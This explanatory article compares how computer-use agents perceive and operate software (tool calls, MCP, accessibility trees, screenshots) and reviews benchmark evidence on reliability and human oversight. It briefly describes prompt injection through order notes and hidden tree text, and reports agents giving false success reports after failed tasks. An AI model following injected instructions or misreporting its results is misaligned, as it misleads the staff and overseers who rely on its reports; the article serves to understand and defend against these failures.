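# How an AI agent's interface to a computer affects its reliability and human oversight

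## How an agent observes and operates a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software on a person's behalf, for example to look up an order, fill in a form or edit a spreadsheet. It is built around a language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so the model cannot press a button by itself. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends it information about the computer, carries out the actions the model writes down, and keeps a record.

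An agent observes and operates a computer through an interface. Four kinds are common: calls to named functions, the accessibility tree that screen readers use, the browser's internal tree of a web page, and screenshots combined with mouse and keyboard events. The choice of interface affects how often the agent makes mistakes and what a supervisor can block beforehand or find out afterwards.

One task serves as the example throughout. A web shop owes a customer $40 on order 1042, and an employee asks an agent to issue the refund from the shop's admin page. A person would search for the order, press Refund, type the amount and confirm. The task is done when the shop's records show one $40 refund against order 1042 and nothing else has changed.

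### The agent loop

Whatever the interface, the agent works in a loop:

1. The harness collects an observation, meaning whatever the agent receives about the computer's state before it chooses an action. For the refund, this could be a picture of the order list.
2. The harness sends the observation to the model, together with the staff member's request, a description of the available actions and some history of earlier steps. The model replies with an action, such as opening order 1042.
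3. The harness executes the action.
4. The page changes, the harness collects a new observation, and the model chooses again.

The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit. In the office-work test described in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the model ends a task by calling a `finish` tool, and most tasks allow 120 turns and two hours.

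Harnesses differ in how often they let the agent observe the screen. Some accept only one action per turn. Others let the model send a batch, such as "click the amount field, type 40, press Enter", and return an observation only at the end. Batching saves turns, but if the first click misses, the agent types into the wrong place before it can notice. The timing of observations also matters. The harness in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, waits three seconds after every action.

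The loop looks simple on paper. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, list what the model has to get right on the way round: it must pick a sensible subgoal, fill in the action's details, recognise an incomplete or hostile observation, keep hold of what it has learned, and stop for the right reason. They describe the thing under test as a configured system

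$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment (here, the shop's software) and $U$ the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. The point of the notation is that a test score belongs to all of $S$. Zhu and Cai's example is SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers wrote commands for searching and editing files specifically for a language model to use; a change of that kind can alter performance while $M$ stays fixed.

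### Four interfaces

An application programming interface (API) call or tool call is a named operation with structured arguments that a program carries out without using the screen. For the refund, the model might call a tool offered by the harness by writing `create_refund(order_id=1042, amount=40.00)`. The shop's server checks the arguments, issues the refund and returns a short structured result. Many harnesses describe their tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The agent can call only the tools that somebody has written, so it can't issue a refund this way if the shop's developers never exposed that operation.

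The accessibility tree is a structured list of on-screen elements with their roles, names, values and states. Browsers and operating systems supply it to assistive technology. On the refund page it might contain an empty text field named "Amount" and an enabled button named "Refund". The agent reads this list as text and picks an element, and the harness then has the browser or operating system fill the field or press the button.

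The Document Object Model (DOM) is the browser's internal tree of a web page's elements. It usually holds much more than the accessibility tree, including hidden elements and the containers that arrange the layout. A browser-debugging protocol, such as the Chrome DevTools Protocol, lets a program inspect and control the browser. A harness can use one to find the amount field in the DOM, set its value to 40 and trigger a click on the button. This works for web pages but not ordinary desktop programs, and it helps only where the page represents its content as elements. Artificial Analysis points out that Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, an element that holds only pixels, so a program cannot read the spreadsheet grid from the page source.

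With vision-based control, the agent receives a screenshot and replies with mouse and keyboard events, usually at pixel coordinates. In Artificial Analysis' illustration, the model fills in a spreadsheet total by clicking at the point (210, 237), typing 200 and pressing Enter. Because the click specifies only a position, the model has to work out from the screenshot which pixels belong to the cell. Researchers call this grounding, a term they also use for picking the right element from a tree. On the refund page, a small grounding error could make the agent click Cancel. But vision-based control lets the agent use almost any program that a person can operate by sight, including old software with no API.

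An agent can observe a computer through one interface and act through another. For example, it can read a screenshot, decide that a refund form is ready, and press the button through the accessibility tree, without having to work out the button's coordinates. It can also read the DOM and then click at coordinates. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, every model observed the computer through screenshots. The Claude models acted through a dedicated computer-use tool, while the others wrote short Python snippets to move the mouse and type.

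*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) divides agents into the two types named in its title. Its GUI (graphical user interface) agents click and type like a person, but they may observe the computer through screenshots or through accessibility trees. A claim about GUI agents in general may therefore hold for one kind of observation and fail for the other. The paper bases its comparison on argument and worked examples, without measurements. In one example, making a calendar appointment takes either a single API call or a series of clicks through the calendar's web page.

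A hybrid agent can use two or more interfaces in one task. UFO, a Microsoft system that Zhang and colleagues describe, calls an application's API where a suitable one exists and otherwise uses the graphical interface. In the shop, such an agent might look up order 1042 with a tool call and then click through the refund form because nobody has written a refund tool.

### Reliability and oversight

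Reliability has three parts. The first is task success, meaning that the computer ends up in the right state. The second is avoiding wrong actions, such as refunding the wrong order (1024), refunding the wrong amount ($400), or refunding twice because the agent pressed the button again when the page was slow. An agent can take a wrong action and still succeed at the task if, for example, it edits the wrong order, notices, and restores it before refunding the right one. The third is avoiding false reports of success, such as telling the staff member that the customer has the money when the customer does not. High average success does not rule out these errors. The leading models score 98% on Artificial Analysis' 52 office tasks using screenshots alone, yet 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points ended with an unqualified report of success.

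An agent that must repeat a task many times without error needs to be more reliable on each run. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each run and its errors are independent, the chance of $k$ successes in a row is $p^k$, as Zhu and Cai note. An agent that gets 95% of refunds right would then have about a 36% chance of processing twenty without an error. Real errors are often not independent. When an agent fails on the same awkward page every time, long runs of success on other pages are more likely than the formula predicts, but retrying that page does little good.

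People oversee an agent's work in four ways. They restrict it, for example by refusing any refund above $50. They watch it, perhaps requiring a person to approve the final click. They reconstruct what happened afterwards. They also correct it by stopping the agent, taking over or reversing a refund. A control on the screen may not work as intended. Zhu and Cai observe that approval requests can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and that people get used to them and click through.

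Reconstructing what an agent did depends on the log, the stored record of its observations, actions and results. A log can contain hundreds of screenshots, so reviewers often work from a trace, which is the part of the log that the software shows them, often in summary. The trace can omit details that are in the log.

Oversight also has to account for outsiders who try to steer the agent. In prompt injection, someone places text in content the agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. For example, a customer could write in the delivery note of order 1042 that staff have approved a full refund.

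### The benchmarks and how they score

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from a few related benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Most of them score agents mainly on the final result and much less on the steps taken to reach it.

WebArena, the oldest of them, runs its own copies of websites so that every agent gets the same pages. Zhu and Cai describe sites for e-commerce, social discussion, collaborative software development and content management. The refund task would fit among WebArena's tasks. Its evaluators check the outcome of a task and do not compare the agent's actions with a reference list. The main score is the share of tasks that the agent completes. According to the comparison table in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), WebArena has 812 tasks made from 241 templates.

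OSWorld (now often called "OSWorld 1.0") extended the approach from websites to whole desktops. It has 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, run inside a virtual machine. Each task has a configuration that sets the machine's starting state and a script that checks the result. Eight tasks need Google Drive and often break, so testers may leave them out, which is why many papers report on 361. According to the research group Epoch AI, agents are not penalized for reaching the target state by an unintended route, and about 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the required feature. For those tasks, the agent has to report that they are impossible.

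A score of this kind can therefore miss wrong actions that don't change the part of the machine the script inspects. It also does little to explain failures. Dong (2026) argues in *OSWorld-Pro* that an agent that mistypes needs a different remedy from one that misclicks, though the final state may look the same for both. OSWorld-Pro splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met each one.

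The scoring scripts also caused errors. By mid-2025, users of OSWorld had reported about 300 problems. Websites had changed, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct answers, such as a spreadsheet formula equivalent to the expected one. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repair, which mostly changed the scoring scripts and left the tasks unchanged where possible. Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable. Sources also differ on whether OSWorld scoring is pass/fail. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper describes the first version that way, but the Verified revision gave at least one script, which compares Word documents, a scale from 0 to 1, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld* page also lists partial credit.

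Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an AI company's copy of the official results, has columns for whether each agent used the accessibility tree and whether it acted by writing code. This information may be the most useful feature of OSWorld-Verified for studying interfaces.

OSWorld-MCP goes further and makes the choice of interface part of the test. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, took the 361 tasks and added 158 tools for seven applications. At each step the agent sees the screen and may either call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. Reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the tasks substantially more efficient and would not help with the other 111. Besides accuracy and the average number of steps, the benchmark reports a tool invocation rate,

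$$\text{TIR} = \frac{n_t + n_g}{N_t + N_g}.$$

Here $N_t = 250$ and $N_g = 111$ are the sizes of the two groups, $n_t$ counts the tool-friendly tasks that the agent completed with a tool, and $n_g$ counts the other tasks that it completed without one. The name is a little misleading because a task enters the numerator only if the agent succeeded, so an agent that always chose the right interface but failed half its tasks would score 50%. The origin of the tools also calls for some caution, because Jia and colleagues had a model write code solutions to OSWorld's own tasks, turned 72 that worked into tools, and pooled them with 192 tools from existing MCP servers. Two reviewers checked each tool, and the team removed duplicates and any that fitted only a single task, but an ordinary company's tools are still unlikely to match its staff's tasks this closely.

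*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the first version. An expense claim, for example, may require the agent to read a policy document, collect receipts from an email account, check them against a bank statement and notice a message that arrives halfway through. Some tasks include a simulated user whom the agent can ask for missing facts. The scoring checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in any order. Ordinary code does most of the checking, and language-model judges account for 11.5% of the total score. Some tasks also have separate checks for harmful side effects, such as leaking a password-like key while uploading code.

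Two summary scores come out of this, and they can differ widely. If task $i$ receives a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, then over $N$ tasks, in the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark,

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

Partial is the average credit across tasks, and Binary is the percentage of tasks with full credit. Four tasks with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give a Partial score of 80 and a Binary score of 25. For a refund, Binary is closer to what the shop cares about, because an agent that finds the right order and opens the right form but enters the wrong amount has done most of the steps without producing a correct refund.

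Two OSWorld 2.0 results may come from different tests even when they use the same type of score. *RSIAgent* reports results on an 82-task offline subset of the August 2026 release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on all 108 tasks of the June release. Its hybrid agent can run shell commands as well as click, whereas the main baselines typically rely on graphical actions. Steel.dev, which keeps a public leaderboard for the benchmark, tells readers to check the note on each row before comparing ranks, because step limits, releases and graders vary.

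## API and tool calls

A call to `create_refund` passes through several checks before any money moves.

### One refund call, step by step

The harness first puts a description of each available tool in the model's prompt. A refund tool might look like this in JSON, a text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order to the customer.",
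  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "US dollars" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` part lists the arguments and their types. The plain-English description matters too, because the model uses it to judge whether this is the right tool. The model then writes a call:

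```json
{ "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": 1042, "amount": 40.00 } }
```

The harness looks up the name and checks the arguments against the schema. If the model had written `"forty"` for the amount, or left out the order number, the check would fail and the harness would return an error without running anything. A call that passes goes to the shop's server, which applies the shop's own rules (for instance, that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid) and issues the refund. The model then receives something like this:

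```json
{ "ok": true, "refund_id": "R-881", "order_id": 1042, "amount": 40.00 }
```

A good error message lets the agent recover. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) gives an example from a simulated web shop. The agent typed a search command for men's dress shirts, and the apostrophe in "men's" broke the command's quotation marks. The feedback identified the missing quotation mark, confirmed that nothing had changed and gave the correct format. The agent dropped the apostrophe, and the second search worked.

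Schema validation catches malformed calls, but it doesn't catch a wrong value of the right type. If the model enters order 1024 instead of 1042, the call passes validation, and the server will reject it only if order 1024 breaks one of the shop's rules. The same is true if the model enters $400 instead of $40 on an expensive order.

### MCP, command-line tools and WebMCP

Under MCP, the shop would run a server that publishes its list of tools, and any compatible harness could fetch the list and call the tools. This saves developers from connecting every service to every harness separately. The drawback is a longer prompt, because a model retains nothing between requests and many harnesses resend the whole list on every turn. GitHub's official MCP server publishes 44 tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) found that four of the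 five MCP-capable harnesses tested sent all 44 descriptions with each request. The fifth, Hermes, sent seven, including one for a tool that looks up the others and one for a tool that runs them by name.

With command-line tools, the harness gives the model a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model relies mostly on what it learned in training about common programs. To propose a code change on GitHub, for example, it can write `gh pr create` followed by a title and a description. This works well for well-known programs, but the model would have to read the help text first to use an unfamiliar one, such as a shop's in-house refund program.

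WebMCP is a proposal, developed mainly at Google and Microsoft, for web pages to supply tools themselves. The shop's admin page would register `create_refund` with the browser, along with a description, a schema and the JavaScript function that issues the refund. An agent in the browser would get the list of tools and call one, and the browser would run the function inside the page, where the employee has already logged in. A site can also turn an ordinary form into a tool by annotating its HTML. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), a tool can ask the user to confirm a sensitive action such as a purchase. The same page lists as limitations that an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has tools, and that developers of complex sites will probably have to rewrite some code.

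WebMCP is still experimental. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, says it is not a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. In June 2026 the group was moving the work to a formal working group, according to minutes from W3C (2026). As of November 5, 2026, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* listed public trials in Chrome and Edge and support in ChatGPT's desktop app. The Edge trial was due to expire on November 17, according to Microsoft's *WebMCP* trial page. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products.

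Support from the other browsers is uncertain. The guide describes the positions of Firefox and Safari as under discussion, but Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, an entry in a catalogue of web features, records a negative position from at least one browser vendor. There is also little evidence of a benefit so far. Chrome for Developers claims higher accuracy than clicking but gives no measurements, and Chrome's *Intent to Experiment* notice lists tool usage and latency among what the trial is meant to measure.

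### How tool use fails

If the shop's developers wrote `get_order` and `cancel_order` but no refund tool, the agent must use the screen, give up, or do something worse, such as cancelling the order to get the money back. If there are several tools, it can choose the wrong one and issue store credit instead of a refund. It can invent a tool name, such as `refund_order`, which the harness will reject. It can call the right tool with arguments that fit the schema but are wrong. Or it can ignore the tool and click through the refund form, which carries the usual risks of clicking.

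Some of these failures do much more harm than others. An invented name usually wastes a turn, but calling the wrong tool or passing the wrong order number can move real money and still return a success message.

Fan, Li and colleagues measured several of these failures in one experiment in *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026). They ran two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks that need no internet connection. The "Thinking" version writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the "Instruct" version does not. Each ran with screenshots, mouse and keyboard alone, and then with MCP tools added. The harness offered up to 18 of its 120 tools at a time, chosen to suit the application in use. Each version could take at most 50 steps per task, and every score is an average over five runs.

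| | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, screen only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Tasks completed, screen and tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks with at least one tool call | 55 of 309 | 32 of 309 |
| Failed tasks reported as successes | 67 of 309 | 102 of 309 |

The same tools helped one model and hurt the other, and both changes were more than twice the standard error. Neither model used the tools much. No tool applied to 79 of the tasks, partly because Chrome, the image editor GIMP and the email program Thunderbird had none. On the other 230 tasks, the Thinking model called a tool less than a quarter of the time. Neither model called a tool on any of the tasks for the media player VLC, although 16 of those 17 tasks had one. With tools available, the Thinking model's prompts grew from about 313,000 to 337,000 tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word, or a patch of an image).

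Calling tools can explain only part of the change in overall scores after tools were added to the harness. The scores for individual applications imply that the Thinking model gained 62 successes over its five runs, 28 of them in Chrome, GIMP, Thunderbird and VLC, where it never called a tool. About half of the Instruct model's losses came in the same four applications. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance variation between runs.

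The Instruct model invented 97 tool names, but all of them came from just two tasks, so nearly all the failures had other causes. Wrong arguments seem harder to fix. Fan and colleagues trained the Thinking model with a small reward for each new tool call that ran without error. Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which it used a tool rose from 3% to 33%. Yet none of the 48 tasks held out from training changed from failure to lasting success. At least 98% of the calls ran without error, but all 23 attempts at a pattern-based find-and-replace and all 16 format conversions failed to do what the task required, and some of them returned success after changing nothing. Adding tool documentation to the prompt also increased the number of calls but not the number of completed tasks.

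This is good evidence that a small model can call a tool and still gain nothing from it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two versions of the model differ in more than whether they reason in writing. It also doesn't show how the far stronger models of late 2026 behave, since they may be much better at choosing tools and filling in the calls.

### MCP against the command line

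The format in which the model sees its tools might matter as well as its access to them. Two studies from 2026 compared MCP with command-line tools, and neither found that one was consistently better.

In August, Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents one six-step GitHub task, which included finding an issue, applying a supplied change to a file and opening a pull request (a request to merge the change). The agents had GitHub's MCP server in one condition and a shell with GitHub's command-line program in the other. The researchers tested seven harnesses and five models, and checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agents' reports.

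In the five harnesses that support both the command line and MCP, agents failed 3 of 19 runs with each. In a set of repeat runs, they completed 25 of 29 with each. But without the smallest model, agents failed 1 of 14 command-line runs and 3 of 14 MCP runs, and one pairing of harness and model failed all four of its MCP attempts. Alier Forment and colleagues decided to exclude the smallest model after seeing the results, and there were too few runs to conclude much about MCP in general.

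The comparison of token use was no clearer. In 13 pairs with the same harness and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical setup typically changed the count by a factor of 1.5. The choice of harness mattered more. With no MCP server attached, the median completed run used about 14,700 input tokens in the minimal harness pi and about 411,000 in Claude Code, although the Claude Code figure rests on only two runs and the two harnesses ran different mixes of models.

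In an earlier round of 21 runs, the agents had the MCP server but could also reach GitHub in other ways. Only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively, and another six used only the shell. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. Removing the credentials for the alternative worked much better, and every recorded command-line run then stayed on the command line. A comparison that assigns agents an interface without checking their calls may therefore be measuring a mixture of interfaces.

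The October study by Shi and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. It used three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (a simulated shop) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). For each environment, they wrote one list of operations and presented it to the model either as MCP tools or as typed commands. Both versions used the same operations, checks and code to carry them out, and differed only in the descriptions, the format of the model's reply and the wording of the feedback. The scores below are out of 100.

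| Model | ALFWorld, command line / MCP | WebShop, command line / MCP | ScienceWorld, command line / MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
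| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 pairings and the command line in 10. The gap can be very large, as with Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, but the same model does better with MCP on WebShop. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which has the highest score on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, varies by less than four points. But a bigger or better model is not always steadier, as Gemini-2.5-Flash varies by more than ten points on ALFWorld.

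Part of the difference comes from syntax. In WebShop, all six models made fewer failed attempts with MCP, which avoids the problem with apostrophes. But two of the six still scored lower with it, so fewer malformed calls did not guarantee more finished purchases. The format also affected which operation the models chose. With MCP, the share of clicks among Qwen3-14B's WebShop actions was six percentage points higher, and the share of searches was six points lower. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often such choices were wrong.

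They also tested a repair in which the model first commits to an operation and its arguments, and the harness checks them. If the model then writes the call incorrectly, it can correct how the call is written but can't change the operation or arguments. On the refund task, this would let an agent correct a misplaced quotation mark without switching to another order. With the repair, Gemini-2.5-Flash improved in all six combinations of environment and format, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. The repair can't help if the agent has committed to the wrong order.

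### Redesigning the commands

Shi and colleagues changed how the same operations were presented. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) changed the operations themselves and kept the tasks, agent and scoring fixed.

Wu and colleagues first tested agents on 255 tasks in four releases each of six desktop applications. The agents worked through each application's software development kit (SDK), the programming library it offers developers. The researchers kept only tasks that were possible in every release. Both models tested succeeded more often with the newest release of every application than with the oldest. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate in QGIS, a mapping program, rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to map national GDP in fixed-width bands. In the old release, the agent had to build eleven bands through a long chain of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns. The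 new release had a single operation for fixed-width bands, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

Wu and colleagues then built ANIS, a system that generates new commands for an installed application. It searches the running program for operations, tries them out, and keeps those whose effects survive saving and reopening the file. Most commands do one small thing, such as setting or reading a property. Others combine steps that agents often perform together, so one command can create a QGIS print layout with its map, legend, scale bar and title. The test covered 368 tasks in eight applications, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model.

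| Interface | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Application's own SDK | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single-step commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with combined commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

A task counts as completed here if any of three attempts succeeds. This standard is lenient for an agent that handles refunds, because it produces higher percentages than the first-attempt success rate.

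CLI-Anything, another system that generates commands, scored very poorly, and Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of its failures to missing commands. The SDK was clumsier but could do everything, and it scored higher. This is the clearest evidence that an interface's coverage matters more than its neatness. ANIS has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In FreeCAD, a design program, its commands completed 77.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the SDK, and a necessary command was missing in 28.6% of its failures there.

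Once the agent could reach the necessary operations, better design made a modest difference to success and a large one to cost. The single-step commands added 3.8 percentage points and cut token use by nearly three-quarters. The ten combined commands added another 2.2 points, although Wu and colleagues derived them from solutions to tasks in the same benchmark, which may flatter the result. (They report that the gain held on a separate set of tasks.)

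Commands for reading the current state mattered more than combined ones. When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use the read commands, success fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, even though every editing command remained available. Some of that drop may have occurred because the agent could no longer inspect a file before editing it or check its work afterwards. A shop could apply this by pairing `create_refund` with a `list_refunds` tool, so the agent can look for an earlier refund before it pays and confirm afterwards that order 1042 has exactly one, for $40.

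## Accessibility trees

An agent without a refund tool can still read the refund page as text, through the accessibility tree. The tree exists for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind people, so an agent can use many programs whose developers never thought about agents. But developers often leave controls unlabelled, and the agent then lacks the same information a screen reader would.

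### Where the tree comes from

Each operating system has its own accessibility API. Applications use it to describe what they have on screen, and a screen reader or an agent's harness uses it to read that description and operate the controls.

On Windows, UI Automation provides the accessibility tree. The tree starts at the desktop, branches into application windows, and continues down to menus, buttons and list items. UI Automation hides many of the differences between the toolkits developers use to build Windows programs. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*, the caption of an older Win32 button, the content of a button in the newer WPF toolkit and the alternative text of a web image all map to one property called Name.

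Apple's standard macOS controls come with accessibility support. A standard button takes its accessibility label from its title, as Apple's *Enhancing the Accessibility of Standard AppKit Controls* explains, so a button titled "Refund" usually needs no extra work. Developers who design their own controls have to add the support themselves, according to Apple's *Accessibility Programming Guide for OS X*. Linux desktops use the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface (AT-SPI).

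Browsers also build a tree for each web page from its HTML and from ARIA, a W3C vocabulary of roles, states and properties that developers can add to a page. A harness can read this tree from the browser or through the operating system.

Besides an element's role, name, value and state, a node usually records its position on the screen, its parent and children, and the actions it supports. A screenshot doesn't show all of this. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a button that currently works. The tree can also contain text that isn't visible on the screen, which gives attackers a place to hide instructions.

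### From the refund button to a press

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Microsoft Research that lets an agent use code, the accessibility tree and screenshots together. The system outscored a rival interface on OSWorld with all four models tested.

Suppose the page contains the HTML `<button>Refund</button>`. The browser turns this into a node with the role "button" and the name "Refund". Wang and colleagues' software reads the node through the operating system and gives it a short reference, such as `r12`. It then strips out clutter and sends the model a few lines of text, roughly like this:

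```
heading "Refund order 1042"
textbox "Amount" [ref=r11]
button "Refund" [ref=r12]
button "Cancel" [ref=r13]
```

To enter the amount and press the button, the model replies with a tool call:

```json
{ "mode": "act",
  "actions": [
    { "type": "type", "ref": "r11", "text": "40" },
    { "type": "click", "ref": "r12" } ] }
```

Before each action, the software finds the live element behind the reference and checks that it is still the same element and can carry out the action. Where possible, it then operates the element directly through the operating system. Microsoft's *UI Automation Control Patterns Overview* describes the Invoke control pattern, which does this for buttons on Windows. On macOS, the equivalent is an action called AXPress. Afterwards, the software reports which values changed and which windows opened. The agent needs that report because a native press can be carried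 out without having the intended effect. AT-SPI, for example, reports only that it invoked the action.

The software assigns references before it shortens the text, so `r12` refers to the same button whichever lines are cut. If that button is gone, the software rejects the action instead of looking for another button with the same name. In a list of orders, the next "Refund" button could belong to a different customer.

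Other agents use the tree only to locate an element and then click it with the mouse. The agent in *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes the coordinates from the tree. It doesn't have to find a button in a screenshot, but if a dialog covers the button, the click lands on the dialog.

### Shortening the tree

A tree can be far too long to send to a model on every turn. Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview* states that the full Windows tree may contain thousands of elements. A tree's size can also change abruptly during a task. When Liu and colleagues recorded an agent scheduling a Zoom meeting, the first observation had 52 elements after filtering, and a later one, with the date picker open, had 468.

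Some of an accessibility tree's length comes from its notation. For one window of the note-taking program Obsidian, OSWorld 2.0's standard XML version uses 30,526 tokens, and Wang and colleagues' version uses 1,237. Very little of that difference comes from pruning, which leaves out parts of the tree. With the same data in Wang and colleagues' format, pruning shortened the Obsidian tree by only 13%, although it shortened the Chrome tree by 44%.

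Windows offers a "raw view" of the accessibility tree, which contains everything, and a "control view", which omits items that serve only for layout or decoration. Most harnesses add their own pruning rules, some of which are nearly harmless. For example, the harness in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) removes a piece of text if its parent's name already contains the same words, so a button named "Refund" isn't followed by a second line reading "Refund".

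Other rules can hide things that the agent needs. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the harness drops every element that is off-screen or covered, and every element without an identifier that the agent could act on. The agent therefore has to scroll to discover a button further down the page, and it could miss a warning that somebody has already refunded the order if the warning has no identifier. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for agents, discarded macOS elements whose text, description and value were all empty. This removes a lot of clutter, but also any working icon button that nobody labelled.

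A more aggressive method keeps only the lines that seem relevant to the current task. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) reports that the FocusAgent system cuts trees by more than half on average and often by more than 80%. An isolated line may be hard to interpret, so the pruning code in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) normally also keeps some surrounding elements, including all those that contain the selected one and up to three neighbours on each side. For a selected "Refund" button, this would probably keep the order number in the same row.

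Takeshita and colleagues tested whether shorter trees help an agent succeed. Their software first separates any open dialog from the page behind it, then removes duplicates and irrelevant elements and cuts down long text, and finally groups what is left by region of the screen. They ran Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 358 OSWorld tasks. They compared the shortened trees with screenshots, the ordinary tree written as a list, and LineRetriever, which uses a smaller language model to pick out relevant lines.

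| Observation | Average input tokens | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | not compared | 7.0% |
| Tree as a list | 8,758 | 15.6% |
| LineRetriever | 3,096 | 15.1% |
| A11y-Compressor | 1,910 | 20.7% |

The compressed tree used 22% as many tokens as the ordinary list, and the agent completed 18 more tasks with it. In the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, compression reduced the average from about 30,000 tokens to about 3,400.

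The shorter tree alone doesn't explain the gain, because LineRetriever also cut the tree by almost two-thirds and success did not improve. When Takeshita and colleagues ran each of their three stages on its own, removing duplicates and clutter gave the same success rate as the ordinary list, 15.6%, and each of the other two stages gave 13.4%. The stages seem to have helped only in combination.

Selecting lines can hide something the agent needs to see. On an airline's website, a privacy dialog was blocking the flight search, but LineRetriever's selection left the agent unaware of it. The agent clicked on the form behind the dialog, and nothing happened. It then tried the keyboard, accidentally moved to the address bar and reloaded the page, which happened to close the dialog. With the ordinary list, which put the dialog's buttons and the blocked form on the same level, the agent also tried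 to use the form. With A11y-Compressor, which listed the dialog separately, the agent dealt with the dialog and went on.

The same gain may not occur elsewhere, for several reasons. A task counted as completed if either of two attempts succeeded, and each attempt was limited to 15 steps. The model was also weak by late-2026 standards, so its poor results with screenshots are weak evidence about the leading models, which do very well on office tasks from screenshots alone. Takeshita and colleagues also wrote layout rules by hand for OSWorld's own applications, based on 145 sample screens.

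The compression can also lose important text. If a paragraph contains none of the keywords from the user's instruction, the software keeps only the first 100 characters. If it does contain one, the software keeps about 50 characters on each side of the first match. For example, the first line of a long staff note on order 1042 might mention the refund, and the last line might record that the customer has since accepted a replacement. The agent would see only the first part.

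Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by shortening only what the model sees. Their software keeps the records it collected, and the model can search them with a `find` command. Searching works well when the agent knows what to look for, but an agent that doesn't suspect a warning exists has no reason to search for one.

### What the tree leaves out

Even an unpruned tree contains only the information that applications provide, and the most common gap is probably a control without a name. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured this gap in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of phone screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Of the elements that need a written description because they show no text of their own, such as icon buttons, only 57% had one. The figure was 72% for buttons but 27% for input controls such as text fields,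 checkboxes and switches, or 31% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name.

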